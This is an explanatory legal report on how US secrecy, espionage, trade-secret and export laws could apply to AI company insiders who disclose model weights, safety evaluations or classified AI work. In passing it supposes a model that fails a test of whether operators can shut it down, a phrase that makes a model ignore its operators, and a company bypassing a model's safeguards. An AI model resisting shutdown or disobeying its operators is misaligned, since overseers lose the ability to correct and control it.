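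How much the government must prove would probably depend on what it wants to keep secret. It could plausibly argue that a working recipe for a pathogen threatens immediate harm. Suppressing a paper on training models more cheaply is harder to justify, because any harm depends on what many other people later do with it. The government would have the weakest case against an employee's statement that her company released a model after it failed a safety test, since the statement informs voters about a danger to them and is of little use to an attacker. A law that covered all three would be easy to challenge as too broad.

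Courts have had few chances to decide such questions. In *Damnjanovic v. United States Department of the Air Force* (2015), inventors of a defense against heat-seeking missiles argued that a secrecy order had violated their right to speak. The government had already lifted the order, so the court held that there was no continuing restriction to rule on. If an inventor sues while the order is in force, the government may withhold the evidence as a state secret. Nestor calls the inventors' position a "Catch-22," and an AI researcher under a similar law could face the same problem.

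### People who already know

Staff still know what they learned before new secrecy rules took effect. Suppose a laboratory accepts a classified contract to develop one of its existing training methods for military use, and the agency classifies the further work. The original method may remain a company secret, but the staff who invented it can probably guess much of the classified work.

An employee who has never signed SF-312, the government's standard nondisclosure agreement, is not bound by its terms. The company can ask her to apply for a clearance and sign, and can move her off the project if she refuses. Her confidentiality agreement with the company still applies. Refusing to sign doesn't necessarily protect her from prosecution, since the main criminal statutes on secrets do not require a signed agreement.

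The government and the company have less leverage over former employees. The government cannot withdraw access from someone who never had a clearance, and the company can no longer dismiss her. But the company can still enforce her old confidentiality agreement, and the Atomic Energy Act applies to her as it does to anyone else. If an official notifies her in writing that something she knows is now secret, she will find it harder to claim later that she disclosed it innocently. A patent secrecy order also binds people outside the company who know about the invention.

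Many researchers at American AI companies are not US citizens, and non-citizens do not qualify for a security clearance. DCSA, the Pentagon's industrial security agency, says in *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* that a non-citizen can at most receive a Limited Access Authorization. This allows access up to the Secret level for one program or project, and it ends when that work does. A foreign researcher could therefore lose access to a project that grew out of her own idea. Export rules may separately restrict what her American colleagues can tell her, even if nothing is classified.

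If an official validly classified information in the files of a laboratory that had no government approval, the laboratory would also have no right under the industrial security rules to keep using it. The government would have to approve the laboratory quickly, take the material away or tolerate the breach. Officials therefore have a practical reason to arrange contracts and clearances before they classify anything.

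### Classification after the fact

An official can classify information some time after it was created if it meets the conditions in the executive order. Section 1.7 of the order makes this harder in two situations. If someone has already requested the information under the Freedom of Information Act, the agency must decide document by document, and a senior official must personally take part or direct the work. If the government has already declassified the information and released it to the public, the head of the agency must approve its reclassification in writing. The agency must also be able to reasonably recover the material "without bringing undue attention" to it, which is nearly impossible for a file that thousands of people have downloaded.

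These rules do not fit a paper that a private laboratory published on its own, because the government never declassified it. Usually the laboratory also owns and controls the information, so the order does not apply. Even if the government bought the research later, an official would struggle to explain how disclosing a public paper could cause new damage. The government could still classify its own assessment of the paper, including the fact that one of the paper's methods works on a particular weapon.

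Leaked information stays classified, so cleared staff may have to avoid discussing a document that their uncleared colleagues read in a newspaper. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a contractor that challenges a classification must keep the information secret in the meantime and can appeal if the agency has not responded within 120 days.

Congress has let the Energy Department restore the strictest protection to some nuclear information. The department can move some data out of the Restricted Data category so that the military can use it more easily. This data becomes "Formerly Restricted Data," which is still classified despite its name. The Federation of American Scientists' *Dept of Energy Wants to Reclassify Some Info as “Restricted Data”* explains that the department originally had no power to move such data back and asked Congress for that power. The U.S. Code now allows this for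 weapons design information if, among other conditions, doing so is in the interest of national security.

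## Which crimes could a disclosing AI insider be charged with?

An AI insider who gives classified information to a journalist would most likely face charges under the Espionage Act of 1917, which carries up to ten years in prison per count. Prosecutors have used the Act against people who wanted to inform the public, not only against spies. An insider who reveals only a company secret is much less likely to face prosecution. As of December 2026, prosecutors appear never to have charged an AI insider with a crime for warning the press or the public about a model.

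### The offenses

The table gives the maximum prison term for one count on a first offense. A judge can add a fine, usually up to $250,000 for an individual. Title 18 is the main federal criminal code, and title 42 contains the Atomic Energy Act.

| Offense | Whom it covers | What prosecutors must prove | State of mind | Maximum term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title 18, section 793(d) | Anyone with lawful access | She passed national defense information to someone not entitled to it, or kept it after an official demanded it | Willful; for information outside a document or object, also reason to believe it could injure the US or help a foreign nation | 10 years |
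| Section 793(e) | Anyone with unauthorized access | The same, but keeping it is a crime even without a demand | Same as 793(d) | 10 years |
| Section 793(f) | Anyone with lawful possession | She let someone remove, lose or steal it, or failed to report that this had happened | Gross negligence, or knowledge of the unreported loss | 10 years |
| Section 798 | Anyone | She disclosed or published classified information about codes or communications intelligence | Knowing and willful | 10 years |
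| Section 1924 | Government officers, employees, contractors and consultants | She removed classified material without authority | Knowing, with intent to keep it at an unauthorized location | 5 years |
| Section 641 | Anyone | She stole, converted or disposed of government property without authority | Knowing | 10 years; 1 year if worth $1,000 or less |
| Section 1030(a)(1) | Anyone who accesses a computer without authorization or beyond it | She obtained classified information or Restricted Data this way, then passed it on or kept it | Knowing access and willful disclosure, with reason to believe it could injure the US or help a foreign nation | 10 years |
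| Title 42, section 2274 | Anyone | She disclosed Restricted Data | Intent to injure the US or help a foreign nation, or reason to believe the data will have that use | Life with intent; otherwise 10 years |
| Title 42, section 2277 | Current and former federal employees, contractors and contractors' staff | She gave Restricted Data to an unauthorized person | Knowing disclosure, with reason to believe that the data is restricted and the recipient unauthorized | None; fine up to $12,500 |
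| Title 18, section 1832 | Anyone | She stole, copied or passed on a trade secret | Intent to benefit someone other than the owner economically, and intent or knowledge that the owner will suffer | 10 years |
| Section 1831 | Anyone | The same | Intent or knowledge that a foreign government or its agent will benefit | 15 years |

Louisiana State University's page *Espionage Act* reproduces section 793 in full. If two people conspire to violate the section and one of them takes a step towards doing so, both face the penalty for the full offense. Under section 793(f), a cleared supervisor who learns that a colleague has illegally taken a defense document home commits a crime if he does not promptly report it. An insider who confides to her supervisor that she has done this may therefore force him to choose between reporting her and risking prosecution himself.

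### What counts as national defense information

Under section 793 of the Espionage Act, prosecutors must prove that the material relates to the national defense, a term Congress left for the courts to define. The section does not use the word "classified" because Congress passed the Act long before the modern classification system existed.

In *Gorin v. United States* (1941), the US Supreme Court read the term "national defense" in the Espionage Act broadly. Mikhail Gorin, a Soviet agent, had paid a civilian investigator for the contents of more than fifty naval intelligence reports, most of them about the movements of Japanese officials and private citizens on the West Coast. The two men argued that the Act protected only the places and things it lists, such as ships, forts and codes. The Court held instead that "national defense" covers the armed forces and "the related activities of national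 preparedness." The reports qualified because a foreign government could learn from them whom the Navy was watching and how well. The Court also left the jury to decide whether particular information meets the definition, so a classification marking is strong evidence but not conclusive.

The appeals court for Virginia and Maryland, which hears many secrecy cases, narrowed the term "relating to the national defense" in *United States v. Morison* (1988). Samuel Morison, a naval intelligence analyst, had sent satellite photographs of a Soviet aircraft carrier to a British defense magazine. The court upheld his conviction but approved a test that covers information only if the government has "closely held" it and its disclosure could damage the United States or be useful to an enemy. The test does not weigh the damage against any benefit to the public.

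In *United States v. Squillacote* (2000), the same court considered a Pentagon lawyer's argument that much of what she had given to a supposed South African official was already public. The court held that official information normally remains protected until it is lawfully available to the public, even if outsiders have guessed it correctly, because a foreign government learns something extra from seeing the American government's own assessment. An AI insider could therefore commit a crime by confirming a newspaper's speculation about a secret test from official knowledge.

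### Spoken and remembered information

If an insider discloses documents, prosecutors must prove that she acted willfully, meaning she knew she was breaking the law. If she passes on information from memory, they must also prove that she had reason to believe it could injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Judges disagree about how much this second requirement adds to the first.

*United States v. Rosen* gave the most support to charging people outside government under the Espionage Act. In 2005, prosecutors charged two lobbyists from the American Israel Public Affairs Committee, neither of whom worked for the government. They had received secrets from a Defense Department official, mostly in conversation, and allegedly passed them to journalists and foreign officials. The trial judge, T. S. Ellis, ruled in 2006 that prosecutors could use the Act against people who receive leaks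 and pass them on. The Harvard Law Review's comment *United States v. Rosen* (2007) highlights this holding. Ellis rejected the lobbyists' free-speech argument because the Act reaches only potentially harmful disclosures, according to the summary in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *District Ct. Op., United States v. Rosen et al* (2006).

But for spoken information, Ellis also required the government to prove that the lobbyists had a bad-faith purpose to harm the United States or aid a foreign government, or at least recklessly disregarded that effect. Prosecutors dropped the case in 2009.

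In 2012, Judge Leonie Brinkema of the same trial court declined to follow Ellis. John Kiriakou, a former CIA officer, was accused of telling reporters about colleagues in the agency's interrogation program, and he wanted to argue that he had meant no harm. Brinkema's *Memorandum Opinion* held that his motive was irrelevant because the statute requires only reason to believe that the information could cause injury. She noted that an appeals court had already doubted Ellis's reading, and that Kiriakou, unlike the lobbyists in Ellis's case, had been trained in the classification rules. He later pleaded guilty to a different offense and received 30 months in prison.

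Brinkema's reading is closer to the words of the statute, and most of the courts she cites agree with it. *Rosen* is therefore unlikely to protect a cleared AI engineer, especially if she has signed SF-312 and taken the training. An uncleared colleague who repeats what she heard has a better argument. But neither can use *Rosen* if she hands over a document, including an electronic file.

### Would AI material qualify?

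No court appears to have decided whether model weights or safety tests are national defense information. The answer probably depends on the government's role in producing or holding them.

The Act's list of protected objects includes a "model," but Congress meant physical models, such as a mock-up of a weapon. A court would more likely treat a file of model weights as a document or as information. The weights of a very capable model easily meet the requirement of being useful to an enemy, because the enemy could run the model. It is harder to say who holds a commercial model's weights closely, because the company does so for its own reasons and the government may not have a copy. Weights that an agency has trained further on military data are a much clearer case. If the state took over a laboratory, it would probably hold all of the laboratory's unreleased weights closely.

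A secret government benchmark of AI capabilities, or a model's score on one, is probably national defense information when it shows which networks an attacker could break into, but a company's own capability test with its own questions probably isn't, even if the result is alarming. Section 793(a), which concerns spying on defense facilities, refers to weapons research done under a contract or otherwise on behalf of the United States. That wording suggests Congress was not thinking of independent commercial research, though it does not limit sections 793(d) and (e).

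It is harder to tell whether safety findings count as defense information, because the same model can have civilian and military users. Suppose researchers find a phrase that makes a commercial model ignore its operators. If the military runs a copy of that model on a classified network, a prosecutor could argue that the finding reveals a weakness in a defense system. The defense would reply that the company discovered the flaw and the government never held it closely. That argument is strong if the company made the discovery on its own, but much weaker if its engineers learned from the Pentagon that the phrase also works on the military copy. The amount of detail also matters, because the phrase itself is more useful to an enemy than a statement that the model sometimes disobeys its operators.

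Military deployment plans are the most clearly related to national defense. A plan to give a model to a particular command, or to use it to choose targets, plainly concerns preparation for war, while a commercial launch date does not. A plan to use a model for domestic surveillance might be less closely related to national defense, but an agency could still classify it if the surveillance served counterintelligence.

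### Codes, copies and computer access

Section 798 is simpler for prosecutors because they need only show that the information was classified and fell into one of its categories, not that disclosure could cause damage. An engineer who adapts a model to translate intercepted messages for the National Security Agency is working on communications intelligence, so she could break this law by describing the project. Information about a model's general hacking skill would not normally be covered, but a secret test of whether the model can break a government's cipher might be. Section 798 also expressly covers publication. In *New York Times v United States*, the Pentagon Papers case, Justice White wrote that he would have "no difficulty" upholding convictions under it even where a court could not stop the publication beforehand.

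An official who takes a classified test report home intending to keep it there violates Section 1924, even without disclosing it to anyone. The section probably also covers employees of cleared contractors, though it refers only to a "contractor" of the United States. Congress raised the maximum penalty from one year to five in 2018.

Section 641 protects government property, including property that a company is still making under a government contract. Model weights that a laboratory trains for an agency could therefore count as government property before the agency receives them. Prosecutors have used this section in leak cases, including those against Morison and Edward Snowden. Appeals courts disagree about whether information alone is property, so the charge is strongest when the accused took a document or a file.

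Liability under the computer-access law, section 1030, depends on how the insider obtained the material. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person "exceeds authorized access" only by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off limits to that person. A police officer who took money to search a license-plate database had not broken the law, because his job gave him access to the database. An AI researcher who copies a report from a folder she may open is probably not guilty under this law, whatever she then does with the report, but she probably is if she uses a colleague's password to reach it. The Court did not decide whether a written rule can put a folder off limits without a technical barrier, which matters on networks where the need-to-know rule limits access. Another part of section 1030 applies to unclassified files on a company's computers,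 usually with a maximum of one year in prison, or five in aggravated cases.

### Restricted Data

The Atomic Energy Act's serious penalties apply to people who disclose nuclear data intending to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or with reason to believe the data will be used that way. Prosecutors used section 2274 against Jonathan Toebbe, a Navy engineer who tried to sell submarine reactor secrets to another country and was sentenced in 2022 to more than 19 years in prison. An AI safety researcher who discloses a model's nuclear answers as a warning has a very different purpose, but prosecutors could still argue that she had reason to believe a foreign weapons program would use the answers once she published them.

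Section 2277 requires no such belief, but the only penalty is a fine. It covers current and former employees of any federal agency's contractors, not just the Energy Department's. A researcher whose company sells software to the Treasury may be covered even if she has never done nuclear work. She would need to know, or have reason to believe, that the answers contain Restricted Data. If an expert has told her that the answers are accurate, she will find it hard to deny that she had reason to believe this.

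### Trade secrets and the Ding case

The best-known AI prosecution involved commercial theft. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material to his personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. The files described the chips, networks and software that Google uses to train large AI models. During this time, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of one Chinese company and was founding another, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

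A jury in San Francisco convicted former Google engineer Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. An FBI official called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. But on August 20, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding intended or knew that the Chinese government would benefit, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Ding had applied for a state-sponsored talent program in Shanghai, but Chhabria thought this suggested at most an intent to "make money off the Chinese government," according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

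The theft convictions stood. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) reports that Chhabria had found "overwhelming evidence" in an earlier order that Ding meant to benefit himself and his new company. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded the secrets to anyone, according to The Wire China, but they did not need to, because copying a trade secret without permission is enough for a conviction if the person had the required intent.

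On September 1, Judge Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay a $2,500 fine and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Soha's Vietnamese report *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc* says that prosecutors had asked for 70 months. The standard sentencing range was zero to six months, but Chhabria found this too low for a theft he considered systematic and brazen, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports.

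Ding faced up to 70 years on the theft counts alone, so the statutory limits are a poor guide to likely sentences. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who took files on self-driving cars from Google, got a longer term of 18 months after pleading guilty to one of 33 counts. The US Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail* says he also had to pay more than $750,000 in restitution. President Trump pardoned him in 2021.

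Both men wanted to profit from rival businesses. An employee who sends the results of a failed safety test to a newspaper usually has no such aim. Prosecutors might still find the economic intent that section 1832 requires if she sold the documents, bet against the company's shares or took the files to a competitor. They could also argue that she meant the newspaper to profit, though this would stretch a law against commercial theft. If she sent model weights abroad, they could also consider export charges.

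### One report, five people

Suppose a model fails a test of whether its operators can shut it down, and an internal report describing the failure reaches a journalist. In the first row of the table, the company has no government work. In the other rows, the company ran the test under a classified contract, and the report is validly classified as Secret. The report contains no Restricted Data and nothing about codes or communications intelligence, and nobody broke into a computer to get it.

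| Who sends the report | Charges the statutes could support | Prosecutors' main difficulty | Risk of prosecution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee of the uncontracted company | Theft of trade secrets (1832) | Proving intent to benefit someone economically | Low |
| Cleared contractor | 793(d); 641; probably 1924 if she took a copy home | Proving that disclosure was potentially damaging | High |
| Government evaluator | 793(d); 641; 1924; a separate offense for officials who reveal company secrets (up to 1 year) | Same as for the cleared contractor | High |
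| Former employee of the contractor who kept a copy | 793(e) or (d); 641; probably 1924 if she took it while employed | Proving when and how she took it, for some charges | High |
| Uncleared colleague who was shown the report | 793(e); possibly conspiracy | Proving that she knew she was breaking the law | Moderate, and higher if the report carried classification markings |

The risk ratings are estimates, since no comparable AI case exists. They would change if the person described the report from memory. Prosecutors would then also have to prove the extra requirement about injury to the United States against the former employee, and the colleague could also rely on *Rosen*. The cleared contractor committed an offense by showing her the report, even if the journalist never receives it.

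The government evaluator could also be charged under section 1905 of title 18, which forbids federal employees to reveal trade secrets and similar business information without legal authority. The law applies even if the report is unclassified, and a convicted employee loses her job.

As written, section 793(e) also covers the journalist who receives the document, because he is not entitled to hold it. The government appears never to have convicted a reporter at an established news organization for publishing such a document, although Julian Assange pleaded guilty in 2024 to conspiring to obtain and disclose secrets.

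### What prosecutors have done

Prosecutors usually charge the person with the clearance. Reality Winner, who worked for a National Security Agency contractor, was sentenced to 63 months in prison in 2018 for sending a news site one report on Russian attempts to hack American election systems. Asif Rahman, a CIA analyst, got 37 months in June 2025 for leaking documents about Israeli plans to strike Iran. Judges give much longer sentences for larger leaks. Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guardsman, got 15 years in 2024 for sharing hundreds of pages of secrets with an online chat group.

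Senior officials have sometimes been treated more leniently. David Petraeus, a former CIA director, gave his biographer notebooks containing highly classified information. In 2015 he pleaded guilty only to violating section 1924, then a misdemeanor, and served no prison time. But in October 2025, a grand jury indicted John Bolton, a former national security adviser, on 18 counts under section 793, partly for allegedly sending diary-like notes about his work to two relatives. He pleaded not guilty. An AI engineer who keeps a private diary of a classified project could face the same kind of charge.

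The closest recent parallel to a cleared AI engineer's case is that of Aurelio Perez-Lugones, a systems administrator for a government contractor in Maryland. In January 2026, prosecutors charged him with illegally keeping national defense information, and a grand jury then indicted him for passing some of it to a reporter. As part of the investigation, FBI agents also searched the home of a *Washington Post* journalist. In April 2025, the Justice Department had withdrawn most of the Biden administration's limits on seeking reporters' records.

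Prosecutors have very rarely used the gross-negligence part of section 793(f). They charged James J. Smith, an FBI agent, under it in 2003 after an informant he was having an affair with copied classified papers from his briefcase. He pleaded guilty only to making a false statement. An AI engineer who carelessly leaves a secret test report on a train is more likely to lose her clearance than to go to prison.

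A 1950 law quoted in the U.S. Code's *Espionage and Censorship* gives prosecutors ten years after an offense to bring charges under section 793, twice the usual federal limit. An insider whom one administration chooses not to prosecute could therefore be charged under a later one.

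## When does sharing model weights or technical data break export law?

An AI insider can break US export law by sharing an unclassified file, sometimes without sending it out of the country. Export rules restrict what foreigners may receive, and they apply to whistleblowers too. As of December 2026, no US rule specifically covers the weights of commercial AI models, so most transfers of them need no license. But the government can impose a license requirement on individual models overnight, as it did for two Anthropic models in June 2026. Models built for weapons fall under stricter rules, which can also restrict publication.

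### Two sets of rules

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover commercial goods, software and technology. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). These cover the weapons and other military items on the US Munitions List, along with the "technical data" needed to design, build or operate them.

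| | EAR | ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| AI example | Weights of a commercial model | Weights of a model built to guide a missile |
| When an export needs a license | Depends on the item, destination, recipient and use | Nearly always, unless an exemption applies |
| Publishing unclassified information | Usually takes it outside the rules | Needs approval first, according to the State Department |
| Maximum criminal penalty per violation | 20 years and a $1 million fine | 20 years and a $1 million fine |

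The maximum prison term is twice the maximum for a count under section 793 of the Espionage Act. Prosecutors must prove that the accused acted willfully, as they must under that Act. Both departments can also impose civil fines without proving willfulness.

### Deemed exports

The EAR treat the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The ITAR have a similar rule, but they count every country where the person has ever held citizenship. Green-card holders and refugees do not count as foreign persons under either regime, but a researcher on an ordinary work visa does.

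A release need not involve a file. An engineer can release technology by explaining it aloud or showing it on a screen, if the other person learns enough from it. But BIS said in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is merely having potential access to it, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

The Harvard Law Review essay concludes that giving someone access to weights probably releases technology under the deemed-export rule in the EAR. The rule leaves out object code, the form of a program that a computer executes and people can't easily read, and an engineer could argue that weights are similar because nobody reads them either. The essay's reading is safer because BIS placed weights under technology, not software, when it created a category for them in 2025.

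### The short life of category 4E091

BIS released its AI diffusion rule on January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Most of the rule concerned advanced chips, but it also created category 4E091 for the weights of the most advanced models. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025), a model qualified if training it took at least 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. BIS believed no existing model met the criteria but expected some to do so soon. Exporters would need a license to send these weights to any country, with a presumption of denial for most destinations outside a listed group.

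The category did not cover weights that anyone could obtain, or closed models trained with fewer operations than the largest openly published one. The effective threshold would therefore have risen whenever a developer released a larger open model. A model built on published weights was also exempt if the company added only limited training. These exemptions make sense for a rule meant to slow foreign competitors, who gain little from a secret model if they can download a better one.

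Companies were supposed to start complying with the diffusion rule on May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, and the head of BIS told his staff not to enforce it, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2025). But an agency has to issue a new regulation to repeal an old one, and BIS took another 18 months to do so. In May 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, confirmed in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect.

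BIS removed 4E091 on November 19, 2026, in an interim rule on remote access to advanced chips. It also removed a provision that had extended the control to weights trained abroad on certain American equipment, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The rule could still change, because BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

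Someone who sent covered weights abroad while the old rule was in effect but not enforced may still face some risk, because the government has five years to bring a case (Pillsbury, 2026). Prosecution seems unlikely, though, since the accused could argue that the Commerce Department had publicly promised not to enforce the rule.

### The letter to Anthropic

The Commerce Department can require a license even for an item that no category covers. It does this by privately sending a company an "is informed" letter. Officials have used such letters fairly often to restrict chip exports to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

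On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to obtain a license before exporting its Mythos 5 or Fable 5 models to any country or giving them to any foreign person, wherever that person was. He also threatened criminal and civil penalties, as Bloomberg's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reported. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company responded by disabling both models for all its customers.

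The government acted after a partner company found a way around Fable's safeguards. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identifies the partner as Amazon. Anthropic called the flaw narrow and said other public models had similar ones. Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30 after Anthropic worked with officials on the cyber risks. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the episode as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

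The legal basis for the letter was shaky. Lutnick cited a regulation about military-intelligence users in a few countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners everywhere. The Harvard Law Review essay also questions whether a foreigner who uses a model over the internet receives an export at all, since she sees only the model's answers, not its weights. The government could reply that users can train a rival model on the answers, a technique called distillation. The essay responds that people can also reconstruct source code from object code with effort, yet the deemed-export rule doesn't cover object code.

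Members of Congress asked in a letter whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the statute requires for controls on emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that no interagency review was necessary (S&P Global, 2026). The company Legion Legaltech sued on June 23, but no court appears to have ruled on whether the department's letter was lawful.

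Most of these objections concern customers who use a model online. They would be less useful to an engineer who gave the weights themselves to a foreign colleague, since that is a release on almost any reading. She would have needed a license to do so during those 18 days, but not the day before they began. It is less clear whether a letter addressed to a company binds an employee who acts against the company's wishes, though she could be liable for causing a violation if she knew about the letter. If she did not, prosecutors would struggle to prove that she acted willfully.

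### What governs weights in December 2026

With 4E091 gone, the weights of an ordinary commercial model probably fall into the EAR's residual class, EAR99. Exporters can send EAR99 items to most people in most countries without a license. They still need one for many transfers to embargoed countries, to people and companies on restricted lists, and for forbidden uses such as developing weapons of mass destruction. Some specialized models may come under older categories. For example, weights trained specifically to generate or deliver hacking tools might fall under the controls on intrusion software.

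The November rule mainly affects companies that supply or operate advanced chips, not employees who disclose documents. But it suggests that the Commerce Department now takes a wider view of its powers. BIS previously advised that a company providing computing capacity to a foreign customer exports nothing, because the customer receives no hardware, software or technology. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the department now asserts some authority over such access, even though Congress has not passed a bill that would grant it. The rule also gives BIS a further power to send "is informed" letters.

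### Why publishing can be lawful when emailing is not

The EAR generally doesn't control unclassified technology and software once they are "published," which eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* defines as making them available to the public without restrictions on further distribution, including on an open website. This definition appears to let an engineer post a model's weights for anyone to download, even if BIS requires a license for them and emailing the same file to one foreigner without that license would break the rules.

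The exclusion covers public files even though a foreign army can download them, because scientists, publishers and their readers would otherwise need a license to discuss technology openly. A license also has little purpose once everyone has the information. The argument for the exclusion is strongest for a research paper and weakest for the weights of a dangerous model, which a recipient can use immediately.

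The definition of "published" does not expressly require the owner's consent, so a leaked file might qualify. No court appears to have decided this. A prosecutor could argue that the upload was itself an export, since the file was not yet public when the engineer sent it. The exclusion for published material also does not affect trade-secret law, her contract or the Espionage Act.

The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that Anthropic could plausibly have invoked the exclusion because its software was so widely available. That argument is weak for model weights, because Anthropic had kept them private and given the public access only to the model's answers.

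The exclusion can also apply before publication. It covers material submitted to domestic or foreign editors of journals, magazines and newspapers, if the sender intends the information to become public once they accept it. A document that a newspaper plans to print fits this description well, but one that a reporter wants only as background fits less well, because nobody intends to publish the technology in it.

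Section 734.8 of the Code of Federal Regulations also excludes "fundamental research" that the researchers intend to publish. This exclusion gives little protection to most staff at frontier AI companies, because research does not qualify if the researchers have accepted commercial or national security restrictions on publishing it.

### Why the arms rules ask for approval first

The ITAR also exempt information in the "public domain," but define that term more narrowly. It includes material available in bookstores, libraries and published patents. Public release in any other form requires prior approval from the responsible government department. The State Department concludes that nobody may put technical data into the public domain without authorization. In 2015 it proposed stating this requirement more explicitly in the regulations, but it appears never to have adopted that text.

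The department worries that publication cannot be undone. If a missile engineer could avoid the license requirement by posting her designs online, the requirement would stop only people who wanted to share them privately. The main objection to requiring a license for publication is that the engineer must ask the government's permission before she speaks. The same objection applies to a law classifying private research.

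A general-purpose commercial model is not on the Munitions List, and military use alone probably does not put it there. But if engineers adapt the model to control a weapon, the new weights and documentation may well be technical data. ITAR's definition of technical data also includes classified information about items on the list. A cleared engineer who gives a foreign journalist a secret report on an AI-guided weapon could therefore face charges under both arms-export law and the Espionage Act.

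### United States v. Roth

John Reece Roth, a retired professor at the University of Tennessee, went to prison largely for sharing research data with his graduate students. He worked on an Air Force project to steer drones with plasma, an electrically charged gas. A small Knoxville company held the contract, and Roth did part of the research at the university. He let a Chinese student and an Iranian student work with the project's technical data without an export license. In 2006 he also took project documents to China and had a report with project data emailed to him there. A university official had warned him that export rules covered the data.

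A jury convicted Roth in 2008 of conspiracy, wire fraud and illegally exporting defense articles, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison. The appeals court in Cincinnati upheld the convictions in 2011. It ruled that prosecutors had to prove Roth knew his conduct was illegal, but not that he knew the data was on the Munitions List.

The Roth case shows that prosecutors bring criminal charges over deemed exports and that an academic setting is no defense. It is less useful for judging the disclosure of a danger in a commercial model, because Roth's data came from a military contract whose terms restricted it, and he shared it privately for his research. The court did not have to decide whether model weights are technical data, or whether Roth could have published the results without approval.

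### Is a file speech?

People who want to publish software have challenged export rules under the First Amendment since the 1990s. None of the main cases produced a final ruling that settles the status of model weights.

Daniel Bernstein, the mathematician who challenged the license requirement for his encryption program, came closest to a complete victory. In 1999, an appeals court panel in California agreed with the trial court, two to one, that his source code was speech, because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other. It also held that the licensing system gave officials too much discretion with too little review by judges. But the full court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion. The government then relaxed its encryption rules, and the case ended without a new appeals court decision.

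The panel limited its reasoning to source code that people can read, which helps an engineer who publishes training code more than one who publishes weights. Its criticism of official discretion is more useful to the engineer who publishes weights, because much the same criticism applies to a secret letter that requires a license until further notice and sets no deadline for a judge to review it.

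Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course. The Commerce Department said he could export a printed book chapter containing a program but needed a license to post the same program online. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the federal appeals court in Cincinnati held that the First Amendment protects source code, even though code also makes a computer do something. It sent the case back to the trial court because the government had changed the rules, so it never decided whether the license requirement was constitutional. The court also said judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. That would favor the government in a case about weights, whose value lies almost entirely in what they can do.

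Defense Distributed, a Texas company, posted files for making a plastic pistol on a 3D printer. The State Department ordered it to take them down in 2013 while officials decided whether the ITAR applied, and the company sued. In 2016, an appeals court in New Orleans refused to let it publish the files during the lawsuit. The majority reasoned that the company could publish later if it won, but that nobody could retrieve files published in the meantime if it lost. The court did not decide whether the files were speech. In 2018, the government agreed in a settlement to allow publication, and several states then sued to stop it.

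A judge could easily apply the same reasoning to weights, since people would copy them just as quickly. The government might also close the publication gap as Commerce did for gun files. When Commerce took over control of most such files in 2020, it made an exception to its exclusion for published material. According to the eCFR, files that are ready for a machine to make certain gun parts remain controlled even after someone posts them online. No such exception exists for weights, but officials could try to write one. The courts would then probably have to answer the question that the earlier cases avoided.

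### Example: three items and three recipients

An employee of an American AI company has a commercial model's weights, its training code and a written safety evaluation. She considers giving them to a French colleague who works in California on a visa, to a journalist in Brazil, or to the general public. Nothing is classified, neither the colleague nor the journalist is on a restricted list, and the Commerce Department has not sent the company a letter. The table covers only export law.

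| Item | French colleague in California | Journalist in Brazil | General public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Probably a deemed export, but normally no license needed | Export, but normally no license needed | Outside the EAR once published |
| Training code | Deemed export, but normally no license needed | Outside the EAR if submitted for publication; otherwise an export that normally needs no license | Outside the EAR once published, except for some encryption software |
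| Safety evaluation | Usually no controlled technology in it | Same | Same |

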